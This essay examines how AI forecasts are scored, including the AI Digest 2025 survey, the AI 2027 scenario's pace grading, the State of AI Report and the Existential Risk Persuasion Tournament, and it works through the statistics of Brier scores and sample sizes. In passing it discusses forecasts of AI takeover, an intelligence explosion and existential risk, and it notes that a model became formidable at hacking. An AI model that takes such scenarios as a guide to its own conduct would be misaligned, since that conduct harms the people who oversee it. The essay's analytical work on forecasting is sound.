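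*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the results of a survey by AI Digest. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI and the organisers analysed the results. Most respondents were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which ran from low to critical. OpenAI raised all three ratings in this table.

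| OpenAI's rating | Median forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Average | | 0.26 | −0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | | 0.25 | −0.69 |

By either rule, the median forecasts did slightly worse than always saying 50 percent, but this is very weak evidence that they were bad. If the events were unrelated, the medians implied an 11.7 percent chance (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65) that all three would happen, and always saying 50 percent implied a 12.5 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.07, which is so close to 1 that it should not change anyone's mind about who forecasts better.

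The three events were also related. They all depended on how one company rated its models in one year, and a single much stronger model could have raised every rating, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Even when events are unrelated, it takes many of them to reveal a small difference in skill. If each event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent needs about 230 events to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring someone who says 60 percent.

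The overall score depended heavily on how one question was resolved. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because OpenAI had just reorganised its ratings. Without that question, the Brier score would have been 0.14, comfortably better than the baseline, but the organisers later counted it as a yes. They did void a fourth question, on whether the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high, because OpenAI had dropped that category. The median forecast for a rise was 40 percent.

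The choice of baseline also matters. The same question on weapons risks appeared on Metaculus as *openai flags high ai cbrn risk by 2025*, where the forecast at one point stood at 10 percent. That forecast scores 0.81, much worse than the survey's 0.49. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that AI could devise truly new threats. They were right about that, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered meaningful help for people with only basic training.

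### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The remaining questions asked for quantities instead of probabilities. The last column of the table gives the rise the median respondent forecast as a percentage of the actual rise. A forecast of no change would score 0 percent, and a perfect forecast 100 percent.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
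| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
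| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% | about 900% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and all five were far better than assuming no change. But for public concern, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast. Epoch AI's analyst compares this error to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate how much their technology matters.

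The survey's combined median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 40 percent, came close to the actual result because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 24 percent, while the survey was open. The median forecast among people who had already answered was below that score, so AI had passed it before 2025 began. People who answered after the announcement forecast too high a score.

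Some of the starting figures were out of date. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have multiplied the figure they were given by two or three. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold. On Cybench, respondents were told that the best score was 35 percent, but a government institute had already measured 45 percent.

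Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey despite forecasting revenue of only about $17 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra first blames a misreading of the question, which asked for December's revenue times twelve rather than the year's total, then admits to simply multiplying the survey's baseline. A high rank shows that a person did better than the others, but that person can still have done badly if nearly everyone got the question wrong.

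Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. If they were well calibrated, about 80 percent of the ranges should have contained it. The actual share averaged 81 percent across the five benchmarks and was 73 percent for public concern, but it was only 58 percent for revenue, so respondents were overconfident about revenue. The roughly 900 ranges are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only seven outcomes and one surprising outcome makes many people wrong at once.

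People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but were no more accurate. The earlier group's mean score on the benchmark questions was −0.014 and the later group's was +0.059, where higher is better. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear 39 percent of the time. Epoch AI notes that people may also expect AGI late because they think benchmarks reveal little about it, rather than because they expect low scores. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the survey tested few people who think they are many decades away.

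### Grade a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* can't have a Brier score because its story attaches no probabilities to events. Its writers instead measure the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If a metric takes nine months from publication to reach the level the scenario gave for six months, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or 67 percent. The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), came out in February and covered events up to the end of 2025.

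| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | 44% |
| 80% coding time horizon | Two versions | | 104% or 66% |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | | Team's own estimate | 17% |
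| Computing power | | | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the team had published two predictions. The horizon was growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, but a third more slowly than in the faulty graph described earlier. There is a strong case for grading against the graph, because readers saw it in 2025.

Overall, the team put progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It got there by averaging within each category and then across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84. The main difference is that seven of the 15 concern computing power. Suppose those seven averaged 95 percent. The other eight would then need to average only 57.5 for the overall mean to be 75:

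(7 × 95 + 8 × 57.5) ÷ 15 = 75

The team prefers the category average because it considers computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. The choice is reasonable, and it isn't self-serving, since it gave the scenario its lowest grade. But it has a large effect on the dates. The next table shows the scenario's timetable stretched to fit each pace. In the scenario, the run from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication.

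| Pace | Source of the figure | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The scenario | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 65% | February, by category | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | February, mean of predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | February, median of predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the forecast date of superintelligence by almost a year. All these dates assume a constant pace. When the team allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecast in the 65 percent row became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

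The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the figure of 65 percent hid the most important result. The whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and that measure was only 17 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that most of the shortfall came from lowering their estimate of how much AI had already been speeding up research in early 2025, which they did after METR's trial found that AI had slowed programmers down.

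As an invented example, suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and the team now thinks it rose from 1.0 to 1.25.

From the scenario's starting point: (1.25 − 1.2) ÷ 0.3 = 17 percent  
From the revised starting point: (1.25 − 1.0) ÷ 0.3 = 83 percent

The second figure is the better measure of speed. But Second Thoughts was right to point to the miss, because AI that starts from a lower level will reach any given level later, even if it improves at the predicted speed.

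### Why the grade rose in August

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Some of the improvement was real. Revenue was even further ahead of the scenario than before, and by spring company valuations were roughly on trend.

The team had also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and left out China's computing budget for lack of data. Suppose five measures had paces of 20, 50, 75, 80 and 100 percent, which average 65. Dropping the slowest raises the average to about 76, even though progress is no faster. Unless someone grades both sets of predictions both ways, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 65 percent came from faster progress.

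Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but less sense for judging how well the team forecasts, because a failed prediction about mid-2025 can't later come true.

The team called its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error and wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than the poll suggests. The poll may be a poor measure, but forecasters rarely question a measure when their forecast turns out right. A fair response is to record the miss and add a new measure only for future predictions.

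By November, the measure with the worst grade, the acceleration of AI research due to AI, had become the most alarming. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right. An earlier section gives good reasons to doubt those estimates. A measure that goes from 17 percent of the expected pace to ahead of schedule within nine months was probably always too imprecise for either grade to be reliable.

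A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic objection, that *AI 2027* tells two stories. AI improves steadily until early 2027 in the first, then suddenly takes over most office work in the second. Accurate forecasts in the first story don't show that the second will happen. The rival camps largely agreed about 2025 and 2026, so most of these results were about equally likely under either camp's view, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1. The results are useful for estimating when the second story would begin, if it does.

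### The parts without numbers

The team judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. The scenario had predicted, for example, that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find users while specialised coding agents began to change their profession. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees that this prediction held up best. OpenAI's shopping feature, which Walmart tried, had underwhelming results, while Anthropic's head of Claude Code said that AI was writing nearly all of the company's code.

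Other verdicts were more debatable. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the team conceded that the real lead was closer to zero to two months. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading doubted that any company was leading, since different ones were ahead in different areas. Another objected to the "on track" verdict for help with biological weapons. That verdict relied on the companies' own risk ratings, and Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing stricter safeguards.

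The mid-2026 section did worse. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips, but by August the team had seen no sign of this.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from outside the team, though its forecasters had contributed more cautious estimates to the original project. They admit they can't measure how much of a story came true, but they found an "unnerving number of parallels" and moved their median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The best parallel is that Claude Mythos Preview became formidable at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, as the scenario's AI does.

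FutureSearch also draws a looser parallel. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their influence or their jobs in May 2027. In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked the decision. The politics may be similar, but nobody would have accepted one event as a forecast of the other beforehand. Anyone who searches a long story for matches will find some, so a fair grader goes through the predictions in order and checks what happened to each.

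For comparison, Todd (2026) assessed several groups' forecasts over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. By Todd's rule of thumb, what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, or 33 to 100 percent of the predicted pace. All the overall grades for *AI 2027* fall within that range.

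### Hits, partials and misses

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months in each edition. The following edition marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with no credit for pace. A partial was right in direction but failed some condition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

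| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count 0 | Partials count ½ | Partials count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Whether the forecasts got worse in 2025 depends on how much credit partly correct forecasts get. With no credit, accuracy fell from 50 to 20 percent, and with full credit it didn't change.

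The scheme is easy to follow, but it can't test calibration because the predictions have no probabilities. It also has no baseline. The State of AI Report explains that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Being right 48 percent of the time is impressive if such events typically have a 20 percent chance of happening, but poor if they have a 60 percent chance. If the writers had attached a probability to each prediction, readers could have checked which is closer to the truth.

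Late events also count very differently under this scheme. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Grading by pace would have given the prediction about 25 percent, because it took four years instead of one. The writers defend their strict deadline by arguing that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing. They are right if someone needs to act on the date, but pace is more useful for correcting the next forecast.

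### What makes a grading misleading

Forecasters usually grade themselves. Lifland chose the scoring method for the AI Digest survey and decided how its questions resolved, while his colleagues competed in it. He stayed off the named leaderboard for this reason. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of those colleagues, in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413, but its list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names. Nothing suggests that anyone cheated, but even honest graders know which answer would suit them when they make close calls, such as whether to count the question on weapons risks.

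The State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree. Some will disagree with the hit it gave to a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It based that verdict on Kimi K3 coming first on a ranking for web development, while noting that this wasn't an overall lead. It also gave a partial to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026, when it should have left the question open because those elections hadn't taken place yet.

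Vaguely worded forecasts are the easiest to score too generously. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Five were about tasks given an 80 percent chance, and five were about harder tasks given a 20 percent chance. One of the harder tasks was to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper.

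That doubt affects Cotra's score. Suppose we score the other forecasts as they stood in August, counting three of the easier tasks as done and everything unclear or unfinished as not done. Cotra's Brier score would be 0.16 if the paper doesn't count and 0.22 if it does. Someone whose 80% and 20% forecasts are perfectly calibrated should expect 0.16, so Cotra's score either matches that or is clearly worse, depending on what "write a paper" means.

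Forecasts need clear criteria even when AI models grade them. Cotra gave much of the grading to two models, Fable and Sol, which produced different answers on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't. Cotra marked the question as unclear.

Easy questions can also inflate a forecasting record. The *AI 2027* team graded as correct a passage describing companies training their models to follow a written list of principles, but pointed out that companies were already doing this when the scenario came out. The choice of questions can also make progress look faster than it is. Cotra found that AI reached the tasks 30 to 50 percent sooner than predicted, but she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

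Setting the criteria before the deadline can prevent many of these problems. The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 come due within weeks, including annualised revenue of $55 billion for the leading company and AI research going 1.9 times as fast because of AI. For the 80 percent coding time horizon, the February grading gives two figures, about three working weeks from the original model and about a year from its successor. A reader asked which one was the prediction. The two are about four doublings apart, so a horizon of two months would be well above the first and well below the second. The three-week figure is the fairer test because it comes from the model the team published with the scenario.

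## Decide how far a track record can be trusted

People score forecasts partly to learn whom to trust on questions that can't be scored yet. Some of the most important questions about AI may stay open for decades, but the longest track records in AI forecasting cover only a few years. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of whether accurate short-term forecasters share a particular view of the distant future.

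### The tournament's first results

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and half specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists, and finally argued in mixed groups. For the long-run questions, the organisers paid bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

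By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
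| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters did worse. If the four results were unrelated, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be:

(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) = 65

But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is closer to 3, the geometric mean of their individual ratios.

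Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps specialists simply expect faster technological change than generalists do, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. If so, their better AI forecasts are weaker evidence of special insight into AI than the table suggests.

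Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. But individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about these. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

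The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Neither the worried nor the unworried participants had a clearly better record, so short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run forecasts to believe, although the organisers had hoped it would.

Two other findings hint that the less worried forecasters are more reliable. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They suspect that people seek confirmation more freely when no result can embarrass them. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. But someone who expects danger only from much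 more capable AI should also make ordinary short-run forecasts, and predicting colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting events.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Thirty-eight questions are far too few to separate good forecasters from slightly better ones. Suppose two people answer the same questions and their Brier scores differ by d on average. On any single question the difference varies a lot, with a standard deviation of s. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of s ÷ √n, and it has to be about 1.96 times that to count as statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The number of questions needed is therefore:

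n = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

With s = 0.2 and d = 0.02, this is (1.96 × 10)², or about 380 questions. A gap of 0.02 is large enough to matter, since being 14 percentage points away from the right probability on every question would worsen the expected score by about that much (0.14² is about 0.02).

Even 380 questions give only a 50 percent chance of a significant result, because the measured gap will fall below the true one about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, 2.8 replaces 1.96 in the formula.

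| True gap in Brier score | Questions for an even chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,537 | 3,136 |
| 0.02 | 384 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 125 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 31 |

On these assumptions, two people would need to be 0.064 apart for 38 questions to give even odds of telling them apart. That is like one of them being 25 points off on every question. Related questions make matters worse. If every pair of the 38 had a correlation of just 0.1, they would carry about as much information as eight independent ones:

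38 ÷ (1 + 37 × 0.1) = 8.1

A small lead should therefore be discounted, and a simple formula gives the discount. Suppose true skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.02. The share of a measured lead over the average forecaster that is likely to be real is:

0.02² ÷ (0.02² + 0.2² ÷ n)

If someone beat the average by 0.05 on 38 questions, we should expect them to beat it by only 0.014 next time, which is 28 percent of their original lead. With 384 questions, we should expect 79 percent of the lead to remain.

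The same noise weakens the tournament's finding about long-run risk. If the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3, a measure this noisy would show about 0.16, and with 169 people the chance of distinguishing that from zero would be only a little better than even. The result rules out a strong link between accuracy and worry, but the tournament could have missed a modest one in either direction.

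Winners' track records need the largest discount. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* describes a contest in which 508 people answered 71 questions. If they had all been equally skilled, with the same variation as above, luck would still have moved each person's score about 0.024 from the average. The luckiest person would typically have been about three times that far ahead, or 0.07. Coming first once is therefore weak evidence of skill, and finishing near the top two years in a row is much better evidence.

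### Kokotajlo's essay on 2026

Few public forecasting records in AI consist of hundreds of scored questions. Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation began with one essay, *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He imagined 2022 in detail, then assumed it had happened and imagined 2023, and so on.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him.

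| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, revenue can repay training costs within a year or so | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion that year |
| China and the US are fighting over chips by 2024 | American export controls began in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse, and new factories were late |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022 |
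| In 2025, developers make models work for longer instead of making them bigger | Broadly right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026 | Right |
| AI propaganda divides the internet into ideological territories by 2026 | It hasn't |

In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right", then lists several exceptions. Alexander was by then volunteering on Kokotajlo's new project, but Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct, was nearly as impressed.

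Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI agents but was partly wrong about how developers would train them. He expected them to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He also says he was lucky with the exact years. The arrival of agents supports his sense of the field's pace, but not his account of how AI would acquire its abilities. The distinction matters for *AI 2027* because its later chapters depend on a particular mechanism, in which AI speeds up its own development.

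He also took some numbers from other people's trends. The essay's figures for the falling cost of training came from Ajeya Cotra's projections, with adjustments. That was good judgement, but it means some of the credit belongs to extrapolation, which also did as well as skilled individuals in the tournament.

Another difficulty is that people remember the essays that came true. Suppose someone with no special insight had a 5 percent chance of writing a story this accurate. If 20 such people had each written one, the chance that at least one would look this good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Nobody knows how many comparable essays there were. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a better one from 2021, which is a fair challenge, and few candidates have emerged, which suggests the pool was small. OpenAI also hired him a year after he published it, when most of its predictions were still untested,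 so his reputation doesn't come entirely from hindsight.

When Collier asked how much the record should make her believe *AI 2027*, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either." The earlier essay ran from models that predict text to models that generate it, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. That is three transitions. He counts about four more in *AI 2027*: large organisations of agents, learning on the job, new designs, and an intelligence explosion. Laplace's rule gives the chance that someone who got three out of three right will get the next four right as well:

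4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 1/2

That assumes the new transitions are no harder to foresee, but Kokotajlo expects them to be harder. The rule also starts from a generous 50 percent for the first transition. Even so, a good record could reasonably lead a reader who had dismissed the scenario to take it seriously, but not to expect it.

### Aschenbrenner's two-year scorecard

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Of its eight main predictions, three were on track two years later, one was wrong, two were open and two were too distant to grade.

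Three predictions were on track: that AI would outperform college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and that investment would surge towards a trillion dollars. Investment was ahead of the forecast. AI revenue was behind, at no more than about $60 billion a year in March 2026 compared with the roughly $100 billion he had sketched. Two predictions were still open: that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that the American government would have a formal project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028.

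Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that freely available models would fade as companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading American ones, at a fraction of the price. He had urged the government to lock down the laboratories because he thought secrecy would give America a lasting lead, and a lead of a few months is a much weaker reason to do so. That is true even if he meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, as they have.

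Like Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner has predicted what AI can do more accurately than how companies and governments respond. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both, so a strong record on capabilities supports only part of it.

His investments also test whether forecasting skill carries over to markets. The hedge fund he runs collapsed in July 2026 while the stock market was calm, according to reports collected in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026). This is weak evidence against his AI forecasts, because a fund can fail through bad timing or too much borrowing even when its view of the technology is right. It does show that foreseeing a technology's progress doesn't make someone good at predicting related share prices.

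### Sceptics with dates and money at stake

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on January 1, 2018, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

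Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction comes true even if the thing never happens, so someone who knows nothing about robots could often be right by choosing late dates. It is fairer to compare his predictions with what others expected at the time. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30 percent of American sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. His predictions that something would happen *by* a given year are riskier, and several have turned out wrong. He expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, but the only two companies offering such flights have both paused them.

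Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that resemble what he doubted but aren't quite what people had promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, since remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do. The distinction is real, but it gives a grader room to avoid admitting that a prediction was wrong. Brooks has also used his discretion against himself, agreeing in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to count taxis with remote helpers when judging whether 50 large American cities would have a driverless service before 2028. He still expects the answer to be no.

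Brooks's best-known success in AI forecasting resembles Kokotajlo's success in forecasting agents. Brooks predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key idea. Large language models fit that prediction, and the paper behind them dates from 2017. But Brooks had no idea it would be language models, calls the date lucky, and guessed as late as the start of 2023 that it might be a different approach. The prediction supports his sense of how quickly ideas become fashionable, but offers little support for his views on what language models can't do.

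Brooks nearly published one more prediction in 2018, about when Bitcoin would fall from about $13,000 to $200. He left it out because he knew nothing about the market. That was wise, but leaving out such predictions can also improve a forecaster's record. Published predictions show how accurate someone is on the subjects they choose, and readers should hesitate to assume the same accuracy on other subjects.

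Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has preferred to offer bets. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to bet on the future of AI. Two years later, Marcus offered to bet against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and an entrepreneur raised the proposed stake to $10 million. Musk's forecast failed. But anyone who expected such AI in 2028 would also have won that bet, so the result is only weak evidence for Marcus's scepticism over a moderately fast forecast.

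A bet with a well-informed opponent is more revealing. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives $20,000. For Brundage to break even, his chance of winning, q, must satisfy:

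2,000 × q = 20,000 × (1 − q), so q = 91 percent

Brundage was thus betting that he had at least a 91 percent chance of winning. Marcus could accept the same terms if he thought Brundage's chance was anything lower, so the two warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. If Marcus wins, Brundage will look badly overconfident, but readers won't learn whether Marcus would have given AI an 80 percent chance or a 1 percent chance.

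In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. On related questions, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that before 2030 AI would pass more than two of the tests Marcus had proposed. They thought Marcus would probably win the bet, but that AI would soon pass some of his tests.

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colburn $250. Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still around on January 1, 2030. If Colburn could otherwise earn 2 percent a year above inflation, the deal makes financial sense for him only if he thinks there is at least a 46 percent chance that the world will end by then. The sum is small, though, so he may have accepted partly for fun.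 Caplan made a similar bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. If Caplan wins, that will be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's main view, which doesn't specify a year.

Famous people's predictions are a worse sample than any of these. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public claims about AI. By August it had graded five of them, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Extreme claims attract attention, so this list would look bad even if most AI forecasters were well calibrated. The hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an event to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

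### What older forecasts add

Some records cover decades, but most of these are vague. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error.

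Always expecting AI in about 20 years isn't necessarily foolish, because someone who thinks each year has the same 3.4 percent chance of producing it will always have a median 20 years away. But on that view, there was only a 12 percent chance that the 62 years from 1950 to 2012 would pass without success (0.5 raised to the power 62 ÷ 20), so a forecaster who held it throughout should have become less confident in it as those years passed.

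Reviews of twentieth-century futurists suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the subject of the forecast. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel assembled by Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. A later review of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein found that Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time. Without probabilities for the forecasts or a baseline to compare them with, nobody can tell whether being right half the time is good.

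Kahn and Wiener's result is encouraging for AI forecasters, since computing had a steady trend to extrapolate, but less so for forecasts of what society will do with AI. Tetlock's experts did little better than chance when forecasting politics about five years ahead, and the tournament's first results cover only about three years.

The next wave of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91), so being right would give us almost no extra reason to trust them over the experts.

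### Whether to defer to good records

One argument for deferring to proven forecasters is that governments already listen to people because of their rank or confidence, and neither is a good guide to accuracy. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how a volunteer team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited in 2011 won a contest against more than 25,000 forecasters and also beat intelligence analysts. Openness to changing their minds mattered more than expertise. The paper accepts that replacing experts with proven forecasters is worth the political downsides only if the skill extends to new areas. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* goes further and treats a forecasting tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, while granting that its forecasts may be wrong.

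*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt superforecasters' track records. Superforecasters are, by definition, the people who scored best, about 1.5 percent of a group of volunteers, and they earned their scores on questions with clear answers, whereas real decisions are messy. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because superforecasters kept doing well after they were selected, which luck alone wouldn't explain. The second is serious for AI, where people don't agree on what would count as AGI.

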